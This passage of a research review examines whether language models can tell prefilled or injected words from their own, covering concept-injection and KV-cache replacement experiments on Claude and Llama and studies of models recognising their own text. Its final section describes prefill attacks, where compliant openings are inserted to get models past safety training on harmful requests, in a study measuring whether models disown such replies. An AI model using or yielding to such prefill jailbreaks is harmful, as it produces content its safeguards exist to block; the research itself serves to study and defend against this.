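The limit on which layers later tokens can read may explain this, whether the model stored an intention or recomputes one. Suppose it takes 15 layers to turn the injected concept into an expected word and another 5 to compare that word with the reply. The model does the first 15 layers of work before the reply if it stored an intention, or after the question if it recomputes one. In both cases, the comparison isn't complete until 20 layers above the injection, so an injection near the top could change the next word but leave too few layers for the comparison. The layer results therefore don't distinguish a stored intention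 from recomputation, but they are evidence against versions of either in which the model can make the comparison at any layer.

The location of the heads that check consistency could also explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that found such heads in the early-to-middle layers of open models. If Opus 4.1 has similar heads around the middle, an injection two thirds of the way up would be too late to affect them, but it could still affect which word the model chooses. This explanation would apply whether the heads compared the reply with an intention or with the topic of the sentence.

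Even when the injection makes the model accept the prefilled word, it isn't clear that the altered model would have said it. A direct check could compare, for each sentence and word, the probability of the prefilled word just before the reply with the probability that the model later accepts it. One pass through the transcript provides both. If acceptance depends on a stored intention or recomputation, it should be highest for the words that the injection made the model most likely to say. If it depends on apparent fit, the model should also accept related words that it was unlikely to choose. Lindsey reports totals for each test but not this comparison.

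### The missing comparison

The most useful missing control is to make the text itself suggest the word. A researcher could rewrite "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" so that the clock is in a bakery, instead of injecting the concept of bread. The prefilled word and the later question would stay the same. For a fair comparison, the researcher could adjust the sentence and the injection strength until the model gave "bread" the same probability just before the reply in both conditions.

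If the bakery sentence raised acceptance as much as the injection does, making "bread" fit would be enough to explain the injection's effect. A bias caused by injection couldn't explain the rise from the bakery sentence, because nothing would be injected. If the sentence raised acceptance much less, the vector would have to be adding something that ordinary text doesn't, perhaps a plan to say the word or a loss of confidence.

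A simpler version could use material from Lindsey's lists, which include a sentence about an orchestra tuning its instruments and the word "trumpets". The word fits the sentence, but a model might be much more likely to answer "music". If the model usually accepted "trumpets" as a prefill without any injection, that would favour the explanation that it judges by apparent fit. If it usually disowned the word, that would suggest it was comparing the reply with something more specific than the topic.

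In an experiment on detecting injections, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*) told models that each trial might involve an injected thought, a prompt designed to make them talk about a certain word, or neither. Llama-70B failed to tell the two manipulations apart, choosing each label about equally often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that changing the text also changes a model's activations, so a model might have access to the change and still misidentify its source.

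By contrast, when Zou and colleagues put the concept word in the text instead of injecting it, the models rarely identified its position as altered. That makes sense because the task was to find something abnormal, and a word in the text produces the activations that normally go with it. The prefill question doesn't require the model to find anything abnormal, so text could work as well as an injection.

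A text-based control still wouldn't separate a stored intention from recomputation, because a sentence about a bakery would change both the original prediction and any later attempt to reproduce it. An experiment could separate them by leaving the injected sentence alone and restoring the activations between it and the reply to what they would have been without the injection. A model that relied on an intention stored there should go back to denying that it meant "bread", while one that returned to the sentence should still say it did. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tried a related change in Llama. Replacing the cached results for the user's message could reverse the model's verdict even after the reply was complete.

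## Overwriting what Llama stored about the user's request

G. and Lindsey worked with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They replaced the keys and values it had cached for one user message with those it had computed for another. Both sets came from ordinary text, so there was no injected vector whose strength or meaning might be in doubt.

### Choosing a topic before the reply begins

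The experiments use eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leaves the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the second specifies a topic, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens. The other seven pairs are about sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

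G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at temperature 1, from both the assistant version of Llama and the base model, and recorded the topics. The base model has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. In all eight domains, the assistant model's replies covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often than the base model's did. G. and Lindsey call this a collapse in semantic entropy, meaning that the model's probabilities are spread over fewer topics, and conclude that the assistant model commits to a topic before its first token.

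The samples show that Llama's choice is predictable, but whether that counts as an early commitment depends on the definition. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment by the probabilities a model gives to complete answers. At each point in a reply, the researchers compared the probability of continuing to "yes" with that of continuing to "no". In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. If 45 of Llama's 50 replies were about pizza, Llama would count as committed in this sense before writing anything, because the samples estimate these probabilities.

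But a predictable answer doesn't show that Llama had stored an intention. Llama could begin "The food I've chosen is" without representing any particular food, and only then arrive at pizza as the most likely next word. The 50 samples would look the same as if it had chosen pizza beforehand.

Other experiments give evidence that models represent a choice in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small classifiers on activations from the prompt, and these predicted better than chance which of four animals a story would feature. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed the information by adding a vector at a single token near the end of a question. This made models more likely to answer with a different noun, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and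 shifted their choice between "a" and "an" before the noun, so the planned word was affecting the text before it appeared. The result held in all 23 models they tested, though the largest had 32 billion parameters, less than half as many as G. and Lindsey's Llama.

Language models don't always plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that Gemma-2-2B planned the end of a rhyming couplet, although earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the ending when given the same opening line.

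Some evidence against stored choices also comes from a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct itself. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate trials, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, its probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1 across the ten questions. Llama's added up to 0.465, and 11 of the models had totals below 0.05.

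A favourite food is easier to keep consistent than a secret number. If Llama is very likely to choose pizza, it can choose pizza again each time it goes back to the request, without having stored the choice. The topic samples are therefore as consistent with recomputation as with a stored intention.

### The effect of an off-topic opening

G. and Lindsey next tested what happens when the reply starts on a different topic. They took Llama's most probable reply to each prompt that names a topic and cut it off after a few tokens, leaving a prefill such as "Haggis is". They then put the same prefill after either "Describe haggis", where Llama would have written it anyway, or "Think of a food", where it usually would not have.

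They measured entropy, which is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum covers every token *w* that could come next, and *H* is zero when the model is certain. Llama's average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 and ten replies per condition was higher after the open prompt in every domain. The paper's abstract and figure caption both give this direction, but one sentence in the main text gives the opposite. A few words that Llama would not have chosen were therefore associated with less confident predictions for much of the reply.

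G. and Lindsey argue that the prefill conflicts with a cached intention. A simpler possibility is that "Describe haggis" gives Llama more guidance about what to write than "Think of a food" does. The base model showed the reverse pattern, so the open prompts don't raise entropy in every model. But assistant training teaches a model to follow instructions closely, so Llama may use the extra guidance more than the base model does. A better comparison would keep the open prompt and change only the prefill, from "Haggis is" to a topic that Llama often picks.

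### Replacing the cached request

The main experiment asks Llama directly whether someone prefilled its reply. The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, gives a 50% probability that researchers wrote the beginning of the reply. It instructs Llama to answer the user's question, look for signs of prefilling and finish with a verdict. The prompt lists unnatural phrasing, an abrupt change of style and an opening that sounds like someone else as possible signs, but doesn't mention the topic. The Claude models in the "bread" experiment had no such guidance.

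The first version tries to make Llama disown a reply that it wrote freely:

1. Llama processes "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", and the researchers save the keys and values for the user's tokens.
2. In a separate conversation, Llama receives "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and writes about a food of its choice, say pizza. Without any interference, it correctly concludes that nobody prefilled the reply.
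3. The researchers replace the user's keys and values in this second conversation with the saved ones. The prompts have the same number of tokens, so each entry has a counterpart at the same position.
4. Llama continues from the altered cache. The reply about pizza is still there, but attention to the user's message now returns information from the request about haggis. Llama gives the verdict that its reply was prefilled.

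The second version tries to make Llama miss a real prefill. The conversation starts with the same open prompt, but the reply is prefilled with "Haggis is". Llama normally detects the prefill, but it no longer does when the researchers overwrite the prompt's keys and values with those from "Describe haggis".

| Reply to the open prompt | Verdict with the original cache | Verdict with the haggis request's cache |
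|---|---|---|
| Llama's own, about pizza | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The same kind of replacement moves the verdict in opposite directions depending on the reply, so changing the cache does not just make Llama generally more or less likely to judge a reply unintended.

In the first version, G. and Lindsey got a false detection in all eight domains, but this counts a domain as a success if the replacement worked at any of the times they tried. Making the replacement at the first generated token worked in five. For the second version, they used the five domains where prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 with the original cache. With the replacement, it fell below 0.01 in four domains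 and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

These are large changes, but each domain has only one pair of prompts. If the replacement worked for only 60% of possible topics, it would still succeed in five out of five about 8% of the time. All the replacement results come from one model and from single-sentence requests. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the prompts are simple and the models they tested are well behind the most capable ones.

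### When Llama makes the comparison

The replacement works even if the researchers make it after Llama has finished its answer and is starting to analyse it. Llama processed the whole answer with the original request in the cache, and the keys and values for the answer's tokens don't change. But the tokens of the analysis and the verdict also attend to the user's message, so they can draw on the replacement.

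A late replacement changes Llama's verdict. If Llama had compared the opening with its intention while processing the opening, and stored the result in the activations for the reply, the replacement would have left that result in place and the verdict should not have changed. G. and Lindsey therefore conclude that Llama makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict. Llama may also make some comparison earlier, but that isn't enough to determine the answer.

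An early replacement is harder to interpret because it can also change the reply. With the haggis request in the cache from the start, Llama might write about haggis, so there would be no mismatch to find. This could be why replacing the cache at the first token worked in fewer domains.

The result also limits where Llama could have stored an intention. G. and Lindsey describe replacing only the entries for the user's tokens, not those for the markers between the user's message and the reply. If those markers kept their original entries, any plan to talk about pizza recorded there was still available, but Llama gave the wrong verdict anyway. Either Llama uses an intention stored on the user's tokens, as G. and Lindsey suggest, or it recomputes the intention from the request.

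### Whether the verdict depends on surprise

Llama might base its verdict on how surprising the response was, rather than on a mismatch in topic. A token's surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. "Haggis" is presumably a surprising answer to "Think of a food". G. and Lindsey found that Llama's activations represent how surprising the latest token was, and that altering this representation changes the entropy of the next prediction. A model with access to this signal could use it to spot text it didn't write.

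To test this, they needed the directions in the residual stream that represent surprise and entropy. They sorted activations according to these quantities and averaged each group, and the averages defined the directions. The cache holds keys and values instead of residual streams, so they couldn't split the replacement itself in this way. At each layer, they computed what attention would output with the original cache and with the replacement, and then split the difference:

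Δ = output with replacement − output with original = Δ_surprise + Δ_rest

Adding only Δ_surprise didn't change the verdict, while adding only Δ_rest changed it as much as replacing the cache did. G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama's explicit verdict doesn't depend on the surprise signal that affects its entropy.

The second half of the result is more informative because it shows that the surprise part wasn't needed. But the test covers only what attention brings in from the user's message, and information about haggis probably wouldn't arrive there as surprise. A later layer could still compare that information with the reply and produce a surprise signal from the mismatch, which the split would not remove. A stricter test would remove the surprise directions from the whole residual stream while Llama writes its verdict.

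Results from a different task provide some support for G. and Lindsey's conclusion. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the same Llama model whether it had written various passages. The model almost never identified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as its own, although they were very predictable to it. Low surprise is therefore not enough to make Llama accept a text as its own.

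### A changed intention or a changed request

G. and Lindsey describe the replacement results as consistent with Llama storing its intention on the user's tokens and comparing the reply with that intention. Later in the paper, they say they have established that a commitment to a topic is implemented there. The results support only the first, weaker statement, because "Describe haggis" is a request to talk about haggis and also makes Llama likely to do so.

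After the replacement, it is as though the user had asked about haggis and received an answer about pizza. Llama could disown the reply only because it doesn't fit the request, as in the apparent-fit explanation of the "bread" result. The other direction has the same problem, since "Haggis is" is an obvious way to begin a description of haggis.

In their work on planning, Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the word a model might be planning already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to that word instead of planning it. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, every replacement comes from a prompt that names the topic.

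The trials without a replacement are some evidence that Llama checks more than whether the reply satisfies the request. A reply about haggis does answer "Think of a food", yet Llama still detects the prefill, possibly because it would have chosen another food. But the wording is also unusual, because the prefill comes from an answer to a different prompt. In a published transcript where Llama answers an open prompt freely, its reply begins "The concept I've chosen to explain is". "Haggis is" lacks such an introduction, as one would expect in a reply to someone who had already named the dish. Prefilling "The food I've chosen is haggis" would show whether Llama reacts to the topic or to the missing introduction.

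### What a cleaner test would need

A cleaner test would change what Llama was going to output without changing what the user seems to have asked. One step towards this is to replace the stored entries for fewer tokens. Both food prompts end with the words "and explain why you find it interesting". Replacing only the entries for those words would leave those for "Think of a food" untouched, while bringing in whatever Llama had computed about haggis by the end of the other prompt.

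*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows why the later tokens might matter. "Prefill" in this title means a model's first pass through a prompt. Li gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is pending, and then an order's status. Replacing the cached entries for the status alone had almost no effect on the decision, but recomputing everything after it changed the decision completely. The models had already worked out what to do and stored the conclusion on later tokens, often punctuation or line breaks.

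Li then kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Moving the cached entries for the later tokens into the other conversation transferred essentially the whole reversal, while moving the entry for the changed word transferred none of it. Since the status was identical in both versions, the later tokens' entries must have held more than a copy of the status.

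For the haggis prompts, a partial replacement would still leave it unclear whether the conclusion stored on "interesting" is that Llama is going to talk about haggis or that the user wants to hear about it. The researchers could separate these possibilities by taking the replacement from a second open prompt. Suppose one wording of the request usually leads Llama to pizza and another, equally open, usually leads it to sushi. They could let Llama answer the first and then swap in the cache from the second.

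| Source of the cached request | What the user seems to want | What Llama would probably choose | Verdict on a pizza reply if Llama checks its own choice | Verdict if Llama checks the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original open prompt | Any food | Pizza | Not prefilled | Not prefilled |
| "Describe haggis" | Haggis | Haggis | Prefilled | Prefilled |
| Second open prompt | Any food | Sushi | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

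Only the last row distinguishes the two explanations. A "prefilled" verdict there would still leave recomputation possible. As with the injected bread vector, testing for recomputation means altering only what lies between the user's message and the reply, which here is the markers. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that markers of this kind and the last token of the prompt were among the positions that carried behaviours added by fine-tuning, which is a reason to try altering the markers here.

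Pairs of open prompts with reliably different favourite answers may be hard to find. The vectors made by Maar and colleagues offer an alternative, because they also changed answers to neutral questions that either of two nouns could answer. A researcher could use such a vector to steer Llama towards sushi while it reads "Think of a food", save what Llama stores for the last few tokens and use that as the replacement. The words of the request would then be identical in both conversations. But the vector might still encode that the user asked about sushi, because Maar and colleagues made their vectors from questions that suggest one noun or the other.

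After replacing the cache in any of these designs, the researchers could ask Llama what the user had requested. If it answered that the user had asked about sushi, the replacement would have changed the apparent request. If it correctly described an open request for any food and still disowned its reply about pizza, a mismatch between the reply and the request would no longer be a good explanation.

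## How models recognise text they wrote

In the prefill experiments, the disputed words and the activations from before them are still available when the model answers. Older studies test whether a model can tell a passage it wrote from passages by people or other models. Researchers usually have the model write the passage in one conversation, then show it the text in a user's message in another. By then the key-value cache from the writing is gone, so the model has no stored intention to look up and has to judge from the text and whatever it learned in training about its own writing. If models can recognise their own writing this way, they might use the same cues to judge a prefill.

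### Choosing between two texts

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on news summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two datasets that also include summaries by people. A model then received two summaries of the same article and had to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its summaries from those of the other two models and people. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

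The order of the options had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders. They also showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. GPT-4 rarely said it had written any text, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say they had written everything. A yes-or-no answer therefore depends on both a model's ability to recognise its text and its tendency to claim any text, and the apology rate for prefilled words has the same weakness.

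The models also tended to rate their own summaries as better, which researchers call self-preference. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and across the fine-tuned models self-preference rose with self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference. In one dataset, swapping the authorship labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of both GPT models. This shows that models favour text they are told is theirs, but they may favour it for another reason when there is no label. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two scores, so both could depend on something more general, such as how decisively a model chooses between two options.

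Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found a simpler strategy that can look like self-recognition. They had ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, write "security questions" whose answers should help a model recognise itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company.

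When asked to identify its own answer, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-3.5 was systematically picking Opus's answer. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models choose the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it. Some models recognised their answers to particular questions more than 90% of the time, often because of a distinctive preamble, refusal or format. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the summary experiment, so choosing the best text could also account for part of its 73.5%.

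Laine and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a text written by a person, had them continue it, and later asked them to distinguish their own continuation from the person's. Lindsey describes the results as mixed, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

### Perplexity and self-preference

A model might favour its own text because the text is predictable to it. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is based on the average surprise of the tokens:

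perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token before reading it. A perplexity of 10 means the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it chose the tokens using its own probabilities.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. They had eight models judge the same replies and measured how often each model agreed with people about its own:

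bias = P(agrees | people preferred its reply) − P(agrees | people preferred the other reply)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. This difference of 0.52 was the largest bias among the eight models. For six open models, the researchers sorted the pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the pair included their own reply.

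These four models could therefore prefer their own writing without recognising it. The result doesn't explain GPT-4's much larger bias, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities. It also concerns judgements of quality, and a model might use other cues to judge who wrote a text.

### A "self" direction in Llama

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether predictability explains judgements of authorship. (Nina Panickssery co-wrote this paper; Arjun Panickssery led the summary study.) They used three sets of summaries and similar tasks, along with the continuation task from Laine and colleagues. In that task, Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so choosing the more predictable text would have identified Llama's text almost perfectly. However,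 the correlation between relative perplexity and Llama's judgements was −0.04, and it never exceeded 0.16 in any of the comparisons.

Llama used length as a cue, since its texts were often longer than the alternatives. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its writing from people's, but mostly not from other chat models'. They also showed it single texts, asked whether it had written them, and counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one. This measure isn't affected by a general reluctance to claim authorship. Llama scored 57% to 66% on three datasets and was close to chance on the fourth. The base model was at chance on all four.

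To find out how the chat model does this, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that it had classified correctly and made a vector by subtracting the average activations for human texts from those for Llama's own. Adding the vector in the middle layers as the model answered could make it claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make it deny having written any. Removing the vector's direction from the activations cut the model's claims of authorship from about half of texts to under 30%. Adding the vector didn't make the model more likely to say yes in an unrelated task about recognising names, so it wasn't just making the model agreeable.

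In another test, the researchers added the vector only to the tokens of the passage, not to the token where Llama gives its answer. Llama became more likely to claim that it had written the passage, and when it had to choose between two texts, the added vector could change its choice. As in the "bread" experiment, changing how the model represented earlier text changed what it accepted as its own. But here there was no earlier intention for the text to match, because the passage came from a user's message.

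The direction may represent how chat assistants sound in general, not just Llama's own writing. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. If Llama was recognising this style, that would explain why it had trouble telling its own text from that of other assistants.

### Results from newer models

G. found stronger recognition in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When shown its own one-sentence summaries, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written them, compared with close to zero for human summaries. But it gave about the same probability for summaries by the base model as for its own. G. also had the model write summaries in personas, such as a librarian or a pirate, and then asked it, without a persona, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's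 summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

Across 22 personas, Llama was less likely to claim a summary when its predictions were much less certain in its normal role than in the persona that wrote the summary (correlation −0.81). Predictability may therefore matter when styles differ widely, even if it is a poor guide to which of two ordinary texts a model will claim. But the comparison between personas can't explain why Llama denied writing the Declaration of Independence. A memorised text should be about equally predictable in the assistant and pirate roles, so by this measure it would resemble the librarian's summaries. Llama may instead have denied writing the Declaration because it had learned who wrote it.

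Models showed little self-recognition in other tests. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model then said whether it had written each text. Nine in ten texts came from other models, so always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to pick the author from the ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

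These low scores partly reflect the models' assumptions about authorship. In its reasoning, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", and in another case it ruled itself out on the assumption that GPT-5 hadn't been released. For the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models wrote only 40% of the texts. A model that guesses this way could fail even if it had useful information about its own style.

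Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive Surgery* that models have information about which texts they wrote. Three open models of about 8 billion parameters were right 39% to 49% of the time when judging whether they had written a single text, but their final-layer activations differed between their own texts and others'. The researchers used labelled examples to build a classifier from these activations, then edited the activations so that the model gave the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. These figures measure how well the classifier separates the texts, so they don't show that the models could use the same differences unaided.

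*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models up to GPT-5 and included a version of the continuation task. Most models scored far below people on self-awareness overall, but that score also covers other abilities, such as knowing which questions one can answer. The human score of 100% on self-recognition comes from a pilot with three people.

The most recent models are much better at identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked models to name the author of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and explained their answers mostly by the texts' style.

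The three models tested could rarely name the exact model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 correctly identified about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but none from the 24 models released in 2026. This suggests that it learned these styles from text by or about earlier models, as an outside observer could. All three tested models also mistook at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which could explain the resemblance.

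As of late 2026, the best models can recognise the style of the main model families, including their own. But Desai and colleagues asked the models who wrote a text, not whether they had written it themselves. Opus 5.5 might recognise Claude's style and still deny writing a particular passage, or claim one written by Kimi K3.

### Entropy on a model's own text

A model may also respond differently to its own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey tested this by measuring the entropy of a model's predictions as it reads, which is how uncertain the model is about each next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. (A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms.) This difference is hard to interpret because the two kinds of text also differ in subject and format.

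Llama and four other chat models answered the same 20 questions, and Llama then read all the answers. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without chat formatting. Placing them in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base version of Llama barely distinguished the chat model's answers from those of other models.

G. and Lindsey repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader, to check whether Llama's answers were easier to continue in general. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect depends on the match between writer and reader. It also persisted when the researchers told all the models to write and read as a pirate or a scientist.

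The effect was larger in bigger models. It was essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. A difference of 0.1 nats is like choosing from about 10% fewer equally likely tokens, and 0.4 nats is like choosing from a third fewer. Each size group contained only two or three models, from different families, so differences in training could explain some of the trend.

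To find out when the effect appears in training, G. and Lindsey used four versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting general text | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | Lower in all three formats |
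| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Lower still, especially outside the assistant's turn |

The first two training stages after the base model don't require training on replies generated by the model's current version. This complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's suggestion that a chat model recognises its text through experience with its own outputs. Learning to write like the training examples may alone make similar text more predictable to the model, though the entropy effect and explicit claims of authorship could develop differently.

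### How surprise affects the next prediction

When a model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, their average surprise equals the entropy, because it chooses each token as often as its probabilities say. Another writer will usually choose more words that the model considers unlikely. To measure how this affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added one of several possible tokens and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly fit a straight line:

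ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

*H* is the entropy before the added token, *S* is that token's surprise, and Δ*H* is the change in entropy afterwards. The slope *a* was similar for chat and web text. The constant β was strongly negative at the start of an assistant's reply and close to zero on web text, for both the chat and base models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 1, *a* is 0.2 and β is −0.3 in a chat. If the added token has a surprise of 1, the expected amount, entropy falls to 0.7. If its surprise is 3, entropy rises to 1.1. On web text, where β is zero, the first token would leave entropy at 1 and the second would raise it to 1.4. A run of expected tokens can therefore make a chat model increasingly confident, while another writer's odd choices interrupt that rise in confidence. However, G. and Lindsey took all the chat measurements at the start of a reply, where a model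 may have several ways to begin but fewer ways to continue, and this could explain some of the drop in entropy.

The earlier result from altering Llama's representation of surprise supports the idea that surprise is part of the cause. Altering its representation of entropy had almost no effect. None of this requires the model to represent who wrote the text. A model's lower entropy on its own writing is evidence of recognition only in the sense that the model responds differently to that text.

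### Comparing authorship with intention

A long passage contains much more evidence of authorship than a single word. If a model wanted to compare its own probabilities with another writer's, it could add up the evidence from each token:

evidence = Σ log (p_self(wᵢ) / p_other(wᵢ))

If the odds start even and each token adds only 0.05 to the natural log-odds that the model wrote the text, one token makes the odds about 1.05 to 1, but 200 tokens make them about 22,000 to 1. A single word has almost no style, so a model can't use this accumulated evidence to judge whether it wrote a one-word prefill.

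A random word can still show that the model didn't write it, because it fits the conversation so badly. If a model would answer "bread" to the sentence about the clock once in 100,000 tries, while a researcher picks it at random from 50 words, the odds are 2,000 to 1 that the researcher chose it. This evidence depends on the conversation, so a model shown only "bread" in a new one would have no basis for judging who wrote it.

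| | Authorship of a passage | Intention behind a prefilled word |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text appears | Usually in a user's message in a new conversation | On the model's side of the same conversation |
| Evidence from style | Often plenty | Almost none |
| Evidence from predictability | Small differences over many tokens | One large mismatch, if the word is random |
| Stored intention | Lost with the original cache | Possibly still available |

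The questions of whether a model wrote a word and whether it was likely to write that word can have different answers. At temperature 1, a model sometimes produces a token to which it gave a very low probability. A researcher can also prefill the word that the model was most likely to produce next, in which case the model didn't write it.

Lindsey suggests that the mechanism behind the prefill results, checking a reply against prior intentions, might also explain self-recognition. In tests that show the text in a new conversation, the model has no stored intention to check. It could still recompute one if the prompt includes the original task, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, by working out how it would have summarised the article. But a model that compared the text with its own token probabilities should have favoured the text with lower perplexity, and Llama-3-8B didn't do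 so consistently. Any comparison it made must therefore have been looser, perhaps of tone or content. Lindsey's suggestion is more plausible for questions about an earlier reply in the same conversation.

G. and Lindsey propose that entropy effects and explicit reports arise by different routes. Their main evidence is that Llama's verdict on a prefill didn't depend on the surprise signal that affects its entropy. They argue that separate routes may explain why Wataoka and colleagues found that preference follows perplexity, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that claims of authorship mostly don't. But a judge that picks the better of two replies also gives an explicit answer, and in Wataoka and colleagues' experiment that answer followed perplexity. The findings may differ instead because one question asks which text is better and the other asks who wrote it. The evidence for separate routes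 also comes from prefills in one Llama model, and judging a passage in a new conversation may work differently.

Ackerman and Panickssery's vector could help connect the two kinds of test. They suggest adding the vector to tokens the model writes and subtracting it from tokens the model receives, to help the model resist fake earlier replies, but they didn't test this. A researcher could also add the vector to a prefilled "bread" without changing the preceding sentence. If the model then accepted the word as its own, a match with an earlier intention could not be the reason, because nothing before the word had changed.

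## Asking open models whether they meant harmful prefilled replies

Lindsey put odd but harmless words into Claude's replies. People also use prefills to get around a model's safety training, by supplying openings that lead to harmful replies. The harm gives a model a second reason to disown such replies. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question, word for word, after harmful prefilled replies. The models are from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and have 3 to 70 billion parameters.

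The researchers took 1,085 requests from four collections that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Each model answered every request twice. In the control condition, it replied freely, usually by refusing. In the prefill condition, its reply began with a prefilled compliant opening, and the model wrote the rest. The researchers then asked the model, in a user message, whether it had meant to give that reply or had given it by accident.

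In the "bread" experiment, the researcher wrote the whole reply, but here the model wrote most of it. A model that says it meant the reply therefore isn't entirely wrong, even if it would have refused without the prefilled opening.

### Claim rate and recognition gap

The claim rate is the share of answers in which the model says it meant its reply. All other answers count as disowning the reply, so the claim rate is one minus Lindsey's apology rate. A small classifier, trained on 3,000 answers labelled by GPT-4.1, scored the answers. On a sample of 200 answers, its agreement with human annotators was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

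Nguyen and colleagues then compared the two conditions:

recognition gap = P(claim | control) − P(claim | prefill)

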